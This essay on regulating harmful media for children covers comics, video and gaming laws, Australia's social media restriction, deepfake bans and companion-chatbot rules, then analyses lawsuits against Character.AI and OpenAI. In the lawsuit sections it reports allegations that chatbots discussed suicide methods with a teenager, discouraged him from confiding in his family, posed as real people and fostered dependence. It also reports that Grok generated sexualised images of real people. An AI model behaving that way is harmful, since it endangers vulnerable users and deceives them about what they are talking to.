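California's law on violent video games never took effect, so there is no evidence of whether it would have worked. Other countries have put similar laws into force. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, and in 2014 South Korea's Constitutional Court upheld a ban on children gaming at night. But a law in force can still fail, either because prosecutors ignore it for decades or because children find another way to get what it restricts, even when officials enforce it diligently.

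### Crime and horror comics in Canada and Britain

Canada acted against crime comics before the United States or Britain. In 1948 two boys in British Columbia who were playing highway bandits shot and killed a man, and both loved comics, according to Graphic Policy's *Making “Crime Comics” Legal in Canada Again* (2017). Davie Fulton, a member of Parliament, campaigned for a ban. CBLDF's *Crime Comics (Still) Illegal in Canada* (2016) quotes his warning of "a real menace to the youth of this country". His bill passed its final reading on 5 December 1949, almost five years before the American comics code.

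The law made it a crime to publish or sell a crime comic, which it defined as a publication made up substantially of pictures of crimes, real or fictitious. That covered *Batman* and most other adventure comics, so police and prosecutors had to choose which ones to pursue. A related provision protected shops that refused publications they feared were obscene or crime comics. As McGinnis records in the Ottawa Law Review, a supplier committed an offence by refusing to sell these shops other publications for that reason.

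Britain's *Children and Young Persons (Harmful Publications) Act 1955* applies only to picture stories that are likely to reach children and that portray crime, violence or horrible incidents in a way that would tend to corrupt a young reader. Prosecutors need the Attorney General's consent to bring a case.

Prosecutions under the Act have been rare. Five months after it took effect, the Home Secretary told Parliament that he had received one complaint (Hansard, 1955). By December 1982, officials had referred 48 cases to the Director of Public Prosecutions, but only two had led to completed prosecutions, both successful, and a third was pending (Hansard, 1982). Both convictions date from 1970 (Hansard, 1974), so the Act went unused in court for its first 15 years.

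So few prosecutions could mean that the Act deterred publishers or that there was little left to prosecute. British horror comics were largely reprints of American ones, and the American code had ended most of the originals a few months earlier. Separating the two explanations would have required counting the horror comics on sale before and after June 1955 and comparing Britain with a country that had no such law.

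Canadian police last laid charges under their law in 1987, against a comics retailer in Calgary. In 2017 the government proposed to abolish the offence along with other "obsolete" ones, such as duelling and pretending to practise witchcraft, Global News reported. Parliament abolished it in December 2018 through *An Act to amend the Criminal Code* (Government of Canada, 2018). Britain's Act remains in force, and the Crown Prosecution Service's *Obscene Publications* still lists it among the available offences.

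These histories partly support the claim that panics leave permanent law behind. Canada's offence lasted 69 years, and Britain's has lasted more than 70, though for most of that time Britain's Act has had almost no visible effect on what people publish. Canada's law was more dangerous because its broad definition left ordinary comics technically illegal long after the alarm had faded, so a retailer could still face charges.

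### Britain's video law and the missing notification

In the early 1980s, British shops rented out unclassified horror films on videocassette. Newspapers called the worst of them "video nasties", and police seized tapes under the general obscenity law. Gough Square Chambers (2015) notes that prosecutions publicized the films and sometimes failed, because nobody could be sure a court would find a film obscene.

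Parliament replaced this case-by-case approach with the Video Recordings Act 1984. A distributor must submit almost every video to the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which the film industry founded in 1912. Examiners watch the video and give it an age category, ask for cuts or refuse to classify it. Anyone who supplies an unclassified video, or sells a classified one to a customer below the stated age, commits an offence. This is co-regulation, because a private board makes the decisions and the state punishes people who ignore them.

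The Act was also much easier to enforce than the law on comics. A prosecutor had to show only that a video lacked a certificate, not that it would corrupt anyone. Courts convicted people under the Act for more than 20 years.

In 2009, officials found that the Act had never been enforceable. According to MCV's *Age ratings law in disarray*, they were preparing to update it for Europe's PEGI game ratings when they noticed that Britain had not notified the European Commission of the original law. A 1983 directive required governments to send the Commission drafts of such technical rules, and the official notes to the *Video Recordings Act 2010* (2010) explain that a rule cannot be enforced against individuals without this notification. Officials had missed the mistake in 1993 and 1994.

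The government told prosecutors in August 2009 to drop their current cases and start no new ones, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Appeal court rejects application to quash convictions*. It then notified the Commission, waited the required three months, and had Parliament re-enact the law in January 2010. People with earlier convictions asked the Court of Appeal to quash them. The court refused, Brick Court Chambers reported, because the failure to notify had made the Act unenforceable but not void.

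For 25 years, British shops followed an Act that any of them could have successfully challenged. They obeyed because they believed a court would punish them if they didn't. The Act was open to challenge because Britain had not notified the European Commission of the draft. A law on AI could fail for the same reason, because European Union members must notify the Commission of many draft rules on online services.

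The Act put an age rating on almost every video that shops could legally sell. It may not have reduced the number of children who watched violent films, since any adult could rent one and leave it on the shelf at home.

### South Korea's night-time shutdown

From November 2011, South Korea barred companies from providing online computer games to under-16s between midnight and 6 a.m. One aim was to help children get enough sleep.

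*Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used national surveys from 2011 to 2015 with about 142,000 respondents aged 15 or below and 102,000 aged 16 or above. It compared how internet use changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. This method removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as faster phones.

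In 2012, daily internet use fell by 3.6 minutes more in the younger group than in the older one. The difference was 3.2 minutes in 2013 and a statistically insignificant 1.1 minutes in 2014, and in 2015 the younger group's use had risen slightly relative to the older group's. Choi and colleagues found no effect on internet addiction or sleep, and judged the policy practically insignificant.

A small average change can hide a large change in a small group. If 5% of younger teenagers had been playing after midnight and the law made each of them stop an hour earlier, average use would fall by only three minutes, and average sleep could rise by no more than that. The survey also measured total internet use, so it could not show whether a child who stopped playing had switched to watching videos.

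Records of individual play are more informative about the heaviest players. *Protecting consumers from themselves* (2020), published in *Marketing Science*, combined these records with spending data. After the restriction, average play fell, but it fell less among heavy players, and the heaviest players played more than before. Spending hardly changed. The law therefore seems to have deterred mainly the children who played less and had the least need of a restriction. The records identify accounts rather than the people using them, so some of the extra play may have come from children using an adult's account.

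In 2021 the South Korean government decided to abolish the shutdown, its gaming curfew for children. Bahk's *Korea to lift game curfew for children* reports that the government said the rule had no positive effect and no longer suited the way people played. The repeal took effect on 1 January 2022, according to ungovr's *South Korea*, and left families to choose their own time limits. The law was unusual among the older restrictions because legislators withdrew it after ten years, when evaluations of it were available.

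### China's limits on playing time

China went further in November 2019, when it required game companies to limit under-18s to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and to shut them out from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government reduced this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and holidays. Players register with an official identity number, and the game logs minors out when their time is up.

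Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, studied China's 2019 limit on playing time using records from Unity, a company that makes software for building games and tracking playing time. The data covered 22 weeks, about 2.4 billion player profiles and seven billion hours of play. They classed a player's week as heavy if the person played for more than four hours a day on six days.

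Heavy play rose from 0.77% of profiles in a typical week before the limit to 0.88% afterwards. The odds of heavy play were 1.14 times as high as before, far below the doubling the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Several countries with no such limit, including Belgium and Sweden, had larger increases over the same weeks. The researchers also followed 10,000 regular players individually and found no reduction. Heavy play did not fall after the 2021 rule either.

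But the records contained no ages, and most players were adults. Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of the time spent on its games in September 2020. If minors also made up 6.4% of the heavy players in the Unity data and all of them had stopped, heavy play would have fallen from 0.77% to 0.72%, less than it ordinarily varied from week to week. For the odds to halve, minors would have had to make up about half of all heavy players.

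Tencent's figure dates from after the 2019 limit, so the share of minors may have been higher before it. Even so, the study is good evidence that heavy play did not fall overall, but very weak evidence about children. It also mainly covers games from small developers, who probably enforced the limit less strictly than Tencent did. Some children may have moved to those games after being locked out of games from large developers.

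Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* uses a national household survey to compare 16- and 17-year-olds with 18- and 19-year-olds before and after the 2021 rule. Among high-school students, minors' internet use fell by about 56 minutes a day relative to adults', from an average of 259 minutes. The share who played games at all fell by 10 or 11 percentage points, from 58%.

Wang found no measurable improvement in study time, class rank or health. He also examined mock university-entrance exam scores for 19,203 students in the city of Binzhou, some of whom had turned 18 during the term and were no longer subject to the limit. He found no consistent effect, although scores dipped slightly in some groups once students were free to play.

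The estimate of 56 minutes is surprisingly large, because Wang calculates that a typical student who fully obeyed the new limit would lose about 48 minutes of gaming a day. Many students did not play games, and about a third of minors reportedly got around the limit with a parent's account, so something else probably contributed, such as pandemic restrictions or a change in how the two age groups used the internet. The results do not cover younger children, because Wang used only the survey's respondents aged 16 to 19. There were fewer than a thousand of them in each round, and they reported their own habits.

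The two studies are therefore compatible. A strict rule backed by identity checks may well have reduced gaming among older teenagers without visibly changing the total across millions of adults. Wang's results on study and health matter more for policy, because the government wanted less gaming only as a means to healthier children.

### Australia's under-16 restriction

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Only companies face penalties, and neither children who keep accounts nor their parents break the law.

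Platforms had restricted 4.7 million accounts by January 2026, according to a statement from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, distributed by Medianet (2026). The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reported that Meta removed about 1.5 million accounts from Facebook and Instagram in the first year. These totals don't show how many children left the platforms. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of the restricted accounts must have been duplicates or disused, and a child can open a new account in minutes.

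eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) is a better guide to children's behaviour. The regulator surveyed children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, just before the law took effect and again three months later. The share of children with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Internet Retailing gives the sample as 803 children, which is large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for a drop of that size.

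Social media use fell much less than account ownership. The share of children using social media, with or without an account, fell from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). A child who loses an account can still watch YouTube without logging in.

Most of the children who kept accounts did not have to evade an age check, so weak enforcement by the platforms explains more of the result than evasion does. Half (50.2%) said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% said they had listed their age as 16 or over, and 18.2% said the platform had judged their age wrongly. Few used a virtual private network, which can disguise a user's location.

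Some children moved to other services. They used messaging services and online games more often, and the share using Pinterest, which eSafety did not class as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. A third of parents were unaware that their child had used social media in the past month, up from 23.3%, so parents' answers are now a less reliable way to judge the law. eSafety had earlier reported a much larger fall in account ownership, from 49.7% to 31.3%, according to The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026).

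Supporters can point to changes in what children regard as normal. The share who agreed that most children their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74%, and fewer thought that children without it were missing out. Parents felt less pressure to allow what other parents allowed. If much of social media's appeal is that friends use it, these changes could lead to larger ones later. So far, most children have reported little or no change in their wellbeing or offline activities.

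eSafety's survey has no comparison group, because the law applies to every Australian child. An independent study in the *British Medical Journal* partly fills the gap. Researchers at the University of Newcastle followed 408 teenagers aged 12 to 17, some of them old enough to be exempt. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), more than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms after three months. Daily use stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16. The last increase hints that younger teenagers would also have used social media more without the law, but the sample is too small to put much weight on it.

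The government has responded by threatening stronger enforcement. In October its communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected legal action against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026). According to ifeng's October 2026 report, the government had doubled the maximum fine to A$109.2 million and given the regulator power to demand documents and question employees. In November the High Court heard two challenges to the law, based partly on the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

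Three months of weakly enforced restrictions provide little evidence of what a well-enforced law would do. eSafety plans to collect data until late 2027. If platforms start checking ages properly before then, its later surveys could measure the law's effects when it is well enforced.

### Sexual deepfakes and nudification tools

Laws on AI-made sexual images differ from all these restrictions because they protect the person depicted rather than the viewer. Since 1995, English law has treated a realistic computer-generated image of child sexual abuse much like a photograph, even if no real child appears in it. The US Supreme Court struck down a similar ban in 2002.

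Since January 2024 it has been an offence in England and Wales to share an intimate image of an adult without consent, including a fake. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created offences of making such a fake or asking someone else to make one, and ministers brought them into force in February 2026, soon after Grok produced a flood of sexualised images. A man who has a chatbot undress a colleague in a photograph can now commit a crime even if he never shows anyone the result. But police will rarely learn of such an image unless they search his phone or the company reports him.

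Britain has therefore also moved to restrict suppliers. In December 2025 the government announced that it would ban nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, and the following month it chose its Crime and Policing Bill to enact the ban. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had already fined the operator of one nudification site £50,000 in November 2025, but the fine was for failing to check visitors' ages. Age checks may keep children off such sites, but they don't protect the people whose photographs are altered.

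The European Union has amended its AI Act to ban nudification. Since 2 December 2026, the ban has covered AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company's safeguards affect whether its general image tool falls under the ban, which partly answers xAI's objection to Minnesota's law. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A separate directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and publishing such images.

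The EU ban is too new for anyone to have measured its effect, but the Grok episode shows that national laws can change what a company's product does. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. X then announced that it would stop Grok from producing pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such pictures were illegal. The company could therefore refuse these requests. The remedy was incomplete, since researchers were still collecting sexualised images of real people from Grok in February and March.

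### Companion chatbots

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires online services to deal with illegal content and protect children, with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue. Legislators designed it for social networks and search engines. In November 2024 Ofcom said the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with other users, if it searches several websites, or if it can produce pornography. A chatbot that only holds private conversations with one user may therefore fall outside the Act, although such conversations are the main reason parents worry about companion apps.

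In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X over Grok's images, but said it could not investigate the making of illegal images by Grok's separate app in the same way. The next month Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to apply the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That would close part of the gap, but much of what worries parents, such as a chatbot that encourages a child to depend on it, is not illegal content.

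China's draft rules for AI companions resemble its gaming rules. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft measures for AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional relationships with users. The draft would require these services to remind users that they are talking to an AI, prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over the conversation when a user talks explicitly about suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companions, and guardians could set time limits.

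A reminder is much weaker than the automatic logout in games because the user can ignore it, but it is also less intrusive for adults. The provisions for minors face the same problem as the gaming limits, because a child using a parent's account looks like an adult. The draft would require companies to detect likely minors from their behaviour. This could catch some of these children, but companies would have to analyse intimate conversations to guess users' ages.

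Australia regulates companion chatbots separately from social media. Its under-16 restriction applies to services on which people interact with one another, so it does not cover a chatbot that talks to one user. Companion chatbots are covered by codes that industry associations wrote and eSafety registered in September 2025, which took effect in March 2026. The codes require companion services to keep children away from sexual conversations and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and to check users' ages where there is a risk of such content. Unlike America's comics code, these codes can be enforced by the state, and a company that ignores them can face fines in the tens of millions of dollars.

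eSafety had begun enforcement before the codes took effect. In October 2025 it ordered four companion-chatbot companies, including Character.AI, to explain how they protected children. Its surveys of 10- to 15-year-olds also ask about AI chatbots, and the first round took place about three months before the codes began. Later rounds could therefore show whether children's use of chatbots changed afterwards, although the social media restriction was changing their habits at the same time.

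## Lawsuits over harm from content

An injured person can sue without waiting for legislators to act, and one large verdict can change what an industry sells. Starting in the 1970s, American families blamed films, songs, books and games for deaths and injuries, but courts rejected nearly all their claims. Families now suing chatbot companies rely on many of the same legal theories, and in 2025 a federal judge let one of these cases proceed.

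### What a plaintiff had to prove

Most of these suits alleged negligence, or carelessness that injures someone. The plaintiff must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to do so, and caused the injury as a result. Courts usually recognise a duty only if the harm was foreseeable. Even then, a court can find that an unexpected event, such as another person's deliberate crime, was the legal cause of the injury instead.

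Under product liability law, a company is strictly liable for injuries from a defective product, so the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. But courts apply this rule to physical objects and not to the ideas in them. The maker of a videocassette would be liable if the cassette exploded, but not if the film on it gave a viewer a dangerous idea.

The First Amendment limits awards of damages as well as criminal penalties. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), speech loses protection as incitement only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it.

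### Ozzy Osbourne and Judas Priest

John McCollum, a 19-year-old with alcohol and emotional problems, killed himself in October 1984 after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records for hours. His family sued Osbourne and CBS Records. They alleged that the song "Suicide Solution" presented suicide as the only way out, and that Osbourne cultivated troubled teenagers as fans and addressed them directly as "you" when he sang.

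Writing for a California appeals court in *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (1988), Justice Walter Croskey rejected the claims. He found no sign that Osbourne intended any listener to die, and no lyric that told anyone to act at a particular time. McCollum was not listening to "Suicide Solution" when he died. Croskey also found no duty of care. He required a very high degree of foreseeability because preventing this kind of harm would mean restricting art. Osbourne had made the recordings years earlier, with no "dynamic interaction" with particular listeners.

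Other families' lawsuits also failed. The Supreme Court let two rulings in Osbourne's favour stand in October 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1992). The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, lists similar failed lawsuits over television and magazines, including one over an 11-year-old who partly blinded himself copying a stunt from *The Mickey Mouse Club*.

The Judas Priest case got further. In December 1985, two young men in Nevada shot themselves after drinking, smoking marijuana and listening to the band's album *Stained Class*. One died at once and the other three years later. Their families alleged that a song contained the subliminal message "do it". The judge ruled before trial that the First Amendment did not protect subliminal messages, because listeners cannot weigh and reject words they do not know they are hearing.

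The families still lost in August 1990, after a trial without a jury. The judge accepted that something like "do it" was audible, but found that it was a chance combination of sounds and that the families had not proved it caused the shootings. They had gotten past the First Amendment, but they also had to prove causation, for which they had little scientific support.

### The Paducah school shooting

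In December 1997 Michael Carneal, aged 14, killed three students at his high school in Paducah, Kentucky. The victims' parents sued several websites, the makers of a film he owned, and the makers of games he had played, including *Doom* and *Quake*.

Judge Danny Boggs upheld the dismissal of their suit in *James v. Meow Media, Inc.* (2002). He reasoned that millions of people shoot characters on a screen and at most a handful go on to shoot classmates, so the companies could not reasonably have foreseen the shooting. Boggs admitted that this looked like little more than an assertion, since it was not absurd to predict that someone like Carneal existed. He therefore also relied on the policy that people may generally assume others will not commit crimes. Courts had made exceptions for defendants who knew that a particular person was dangerous, but these companies "had no idea Carneal even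 existed".

Boggs also doubted that courts could supervise a rule made by a jury. When a legislature restricts speech to children, judges can read the statute and ask whether a narrower one would do. After a negligence verdict, nobody would know which missing precaution had persuaded the jury. Jurors would weigh the burden of precautions against three deaths, without considering the value of the speech. He thought legislators should make such rules.

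### A radio contest and a murder manual

Plaintiffs won a few cases. Croskey distinguished one of them, *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers chasing the disc jockey forced a motorist off the road, killing the motorist. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because it had repeatedly urged listeners, in real time, to do something obviously dangerous.

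*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual on contract killing that James Perry used when he murdered three people for money in 1993. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting the murders. Paladin agreed, for the purposes of its defence, that it had intended the book to train murderers, but argued that the First Amendment still protected the book.

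A federal appeals court disagreed. In the edited opinion published by Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), Judge Michael Luttig distinguished advocating crime in general from giving step-by-step instructions intended to help someone commit one. He said the ruling would not expose broadcasters to suits over copycat crimes, because a broadcaster does not intend anyone to copy what it shows. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

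*Rice* is a narrow exception because few publishers would concede that they intended to help criminals. It is also of limited use against AI companies, because a developer that trains its model to refuse requests for help with murder intends to prevent such help, even if the model sometimes complies. Judge Luttig warned that the First Amendment may bar liability when a speaker could have foreseen the misuse of information but did not intend it.

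### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer, a Florida teenager, started using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after he turned 14. He became attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. She alleged that the app misrepresented itself as a real person and a lover, and that its design had made her son dependent on it. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that the chatbots' memory captured "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

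Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case, relying on the Osbourne suit and a similar one over the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. Its lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference," according to Courthouse News.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to the order quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The alleged defects included having no age checks and no way to report problems. Conway also found a duty of care, because the defendants had released a product that created a foreseeable risk they could control. She allowed a claim of deceptive marketing, based partly on characters labelled as therapists.

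On free speech, Conway held that the company could assert its users' right to receive information, but she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. She had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and she left the question open. Courthouse News overstated the decision by reporting it as a ruling that language models are not speech.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman wrote that Conway was clearly wrong to doubt that chatbot output is speech, since stringing words together is speech. He also thought the line between an app's defects and its ideas was illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. As with chatbot statutes, that objection is stronger against claims about affectionate messages than against claims about missing age checks. Goldman added that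 the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online, but five weeks after Conway's ruling the Supreme Court upheld such a requirement for pornography sites.

Conway allowed a claim that Google had supplied a component of a defective product, because Character.AI's technology began at Google. Goldman's more practical concern is that if supplying a model is enough for liability, developers have a reason to stop letting other companies build on their models. But Garcia also alleged that Google's own employees had warned in 2021 that people might read too much into a chatbot's words.

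Outside groups disagreed about whether chatbot output is speech. EFF warned that if it were not, the government could ban chatbots that criticised it. TLPC, a University of Colorado law clinic, argued that the output lacks human intent and expressive purpose. If the output is protected speech and the incitement test applies, claims about what a chatbot wrote will almost always fail, because nobody at the company intended a user's death.

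Courts did not resolve the question in this case. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, had urged higher courts to take up the question immediately, but Garcia, Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms. Conway's order can persuade other judges but does not bind them.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and killed himself the following April. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, offered to help write a note and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

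OpenAI denied responsibility that November. It said that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal before he used it, and that he had got around its safeguards and broken the terms of use. Both sides' counts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline and then continue a dangerous conversation. The terms-of-use argument is weak on foreseeability, since any company can expect a desperate teenager to break its rules. The argument that he was already suicidal is better, because it bears on whether he would have died without ChatGPT.

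These facts differ from the music and game cases in ways that help the parents. OpenAI's system composed each reply for one person, which is the "dynamic interaction" that Croskey had found missing. The parents also have a record of the conversation, while McCollum's family could only guess how he understood the songs. If the allegation about flagged messages is true, OpenAI had information about this particular user, unlike the companies in the Paducah case.

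A company can hold information that none of its employees know about. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Software may have processed all his messages without any employee reading them. But if more employees read conversations, the company faces complaints about privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a suit by users who object that outside contractors read their conversations.

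Warning signs of suicide are far more common than suicides. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At the world average rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 1,400 of 800 million people would die by suicide each week. Even if all 1,400 had shown such signs to ChatGPT, they would make up only about one in 870 of the users who showed them.

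OpenAI can therefore foresee that some of these users are in danger, but it cannot tell which ones. Whether that creates a duty should depend on how burdensome the precaution is. Croskey noted that courts require less foreseeability when simple measures would prevent the harm. Showing a hotline number or refusing to discuss methods is a small burden, even if 869 of 870 people would have survived without it. Sending the police to all their homes would be intrusive and sometimes dangerous.

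Lawyers have organised many similar claims. On 14 October 2026, the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, adding to about a dozen earlier ones (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). One concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). California courts have grouped many of these cases into one proceeding, which should reduce the risk of inconsistent rulings on the same design features.

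### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from most liability for what other people post. It forbids courts to treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". That term covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If a user libels someone on a social network, the victim can generally sue the user but not the network.

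Section 230 immunity fits a chatbot's reply poorly, because the company's own system writes the reply. The user supplies the prompt, but the company is still at least partly responsible for the result. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content, though his remark was not a ruling. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's case, but OpenAI listed it among its defences in *Raine*.

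The company's argument for immunity is stronger when its chatbot quotes a web page word for word, since someone else wrote the harmful passage. A summary is harder to classify because a false accusation in it may come from a newspaper or be invented by the model. A social network keeps its immunity when a user uploads an AI image made elsewhere, but X's immunity is much more doubtful when its own chatbot, Grok, makes and posts the image.

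Lawsuits over a product's design can avoid Section 230 even when users write the content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued Snapchat's owner after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. One of the boys had been using a filter that displayed his speed. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed because the parents objected to the filter and not to anything a user had posted. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases also challenge the design, to avoid both Section 230 and the rule that ideas are not products.

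### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June. The eight states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical. They accuse OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

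The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and orders to change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, a demand that has little to do with teenagers' conversations with ChatGPT.

Consumer-protection law makes the states' task easier than a bereaved family's, because they can argue that OpenAI misled customers about safety without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The First Amendment also gives misleading commercial claims little protection. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the complaints cite the 12+ and 13+ ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app, so a company's own age rating can be used as evidence against it. But OpenAI can answer that "safe" never meant free of all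 risk, so the states will need to identify specific promises that it broke.

OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading" protections for different ages and wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) reports the company's further claims that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. Those figures do not refute the allegations about a vulnerable minority. If 2% of teenage users spent three hours a day on ChatGPT, they would add only 3.6 minutes to the average.

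Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents may predate ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August. Later safeguards would not excuse earlier false claims, but they could affect which changes a court orders.

The states suing OpenAI can build on a recent success against Meta. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and new child-safety measures, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and settling claims by nearly every state. The coalition against OpenAI is much smaller. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, and that seven of the eight now suing OpenAI are Republicans.

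Texas filed its own suit on 23 October. It seeks a ban on ChatGPT for minors in the state, $10,000 per violation and independent safety reviews, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (2026). Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was backing the Senate campaign of Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general. Musk's support is a reason to examine the claims carefully, but it does not make them false. The proposed ban goes well beyond correcting misleading statements and would raise the same free-speech objections as a statute.

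### Character.AI's bankruptcy

In October 2025 Character.AI, which had been worth more than $1 billion, announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of these conversations a day. They could still use other features, such as making stories and videos. The company settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026.

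Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. Forty-two attorneys general then objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The service will keep running, and the buyer will receive adults' data but not the accounts or data of under-18s.

The lawsuits probably contributed, through legal costs and perhaps the loss of teenage users, but the timing suggests other causes too. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google hired back Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. Character.AI then had to compete with larger companies that offered increasingly capable chatbots. Outsiders cannot say how much each of these cost the company without seeing its financial accounts.

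Bankruptcy limits how well lawsuits work as regulation. A court usually halts private suits against a bankrupt company, and injured people may recover only part of what it owes them. The buyer of its assets often takes them free of earlier claims. The threat of damages therefore deters companies that can pay, such as Google and OpenAI, more than the maker of a small companion app, who can close the business and reopen under another name.

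### A statutory duty of care

Legislators could create the duty themselves. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people and attorneys general sue over defective design or missing warnings. The Kids Online Safety Act, an older Senate bill, would require online platforms to use reasonable care to prevent listed harms to minors when designing features.

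With a statute, families would not have to argue in each lawsuit about whether a chatbot is a product. A regulator could enforce the statute before anyone died. It could also examine companies' records to see how often safeguards fail, whereas a jury sees the conversation that ended in a death but not the ones in which the same design helped someone.

But a general duty of "reasonable care" would leave the problem that Boggs identified, because companies still would not know which precautions a jury might demand. His worry about ignoring the value of speech also applies. Suppose a filter costs a company $2 million and prevents one death, which a court values at $10 million. A company that omits the filter looks negligent. Now suppose the filter also blocks 100,000 harmless conversations worth $80 each to users. The full cost is then $10 million, which equals the benefit. Jurors who count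 only the company's expenses will demand too much filtering.

A duty to notice warning signs would probably lead companies to make chatbots that end any conversation in which someone mentions suicide. That would protect the companies, but it could abandon people who have nobody else to talk to at that moment. The duty would also encourage companies to read more private conversations and collect more information about users' ages.

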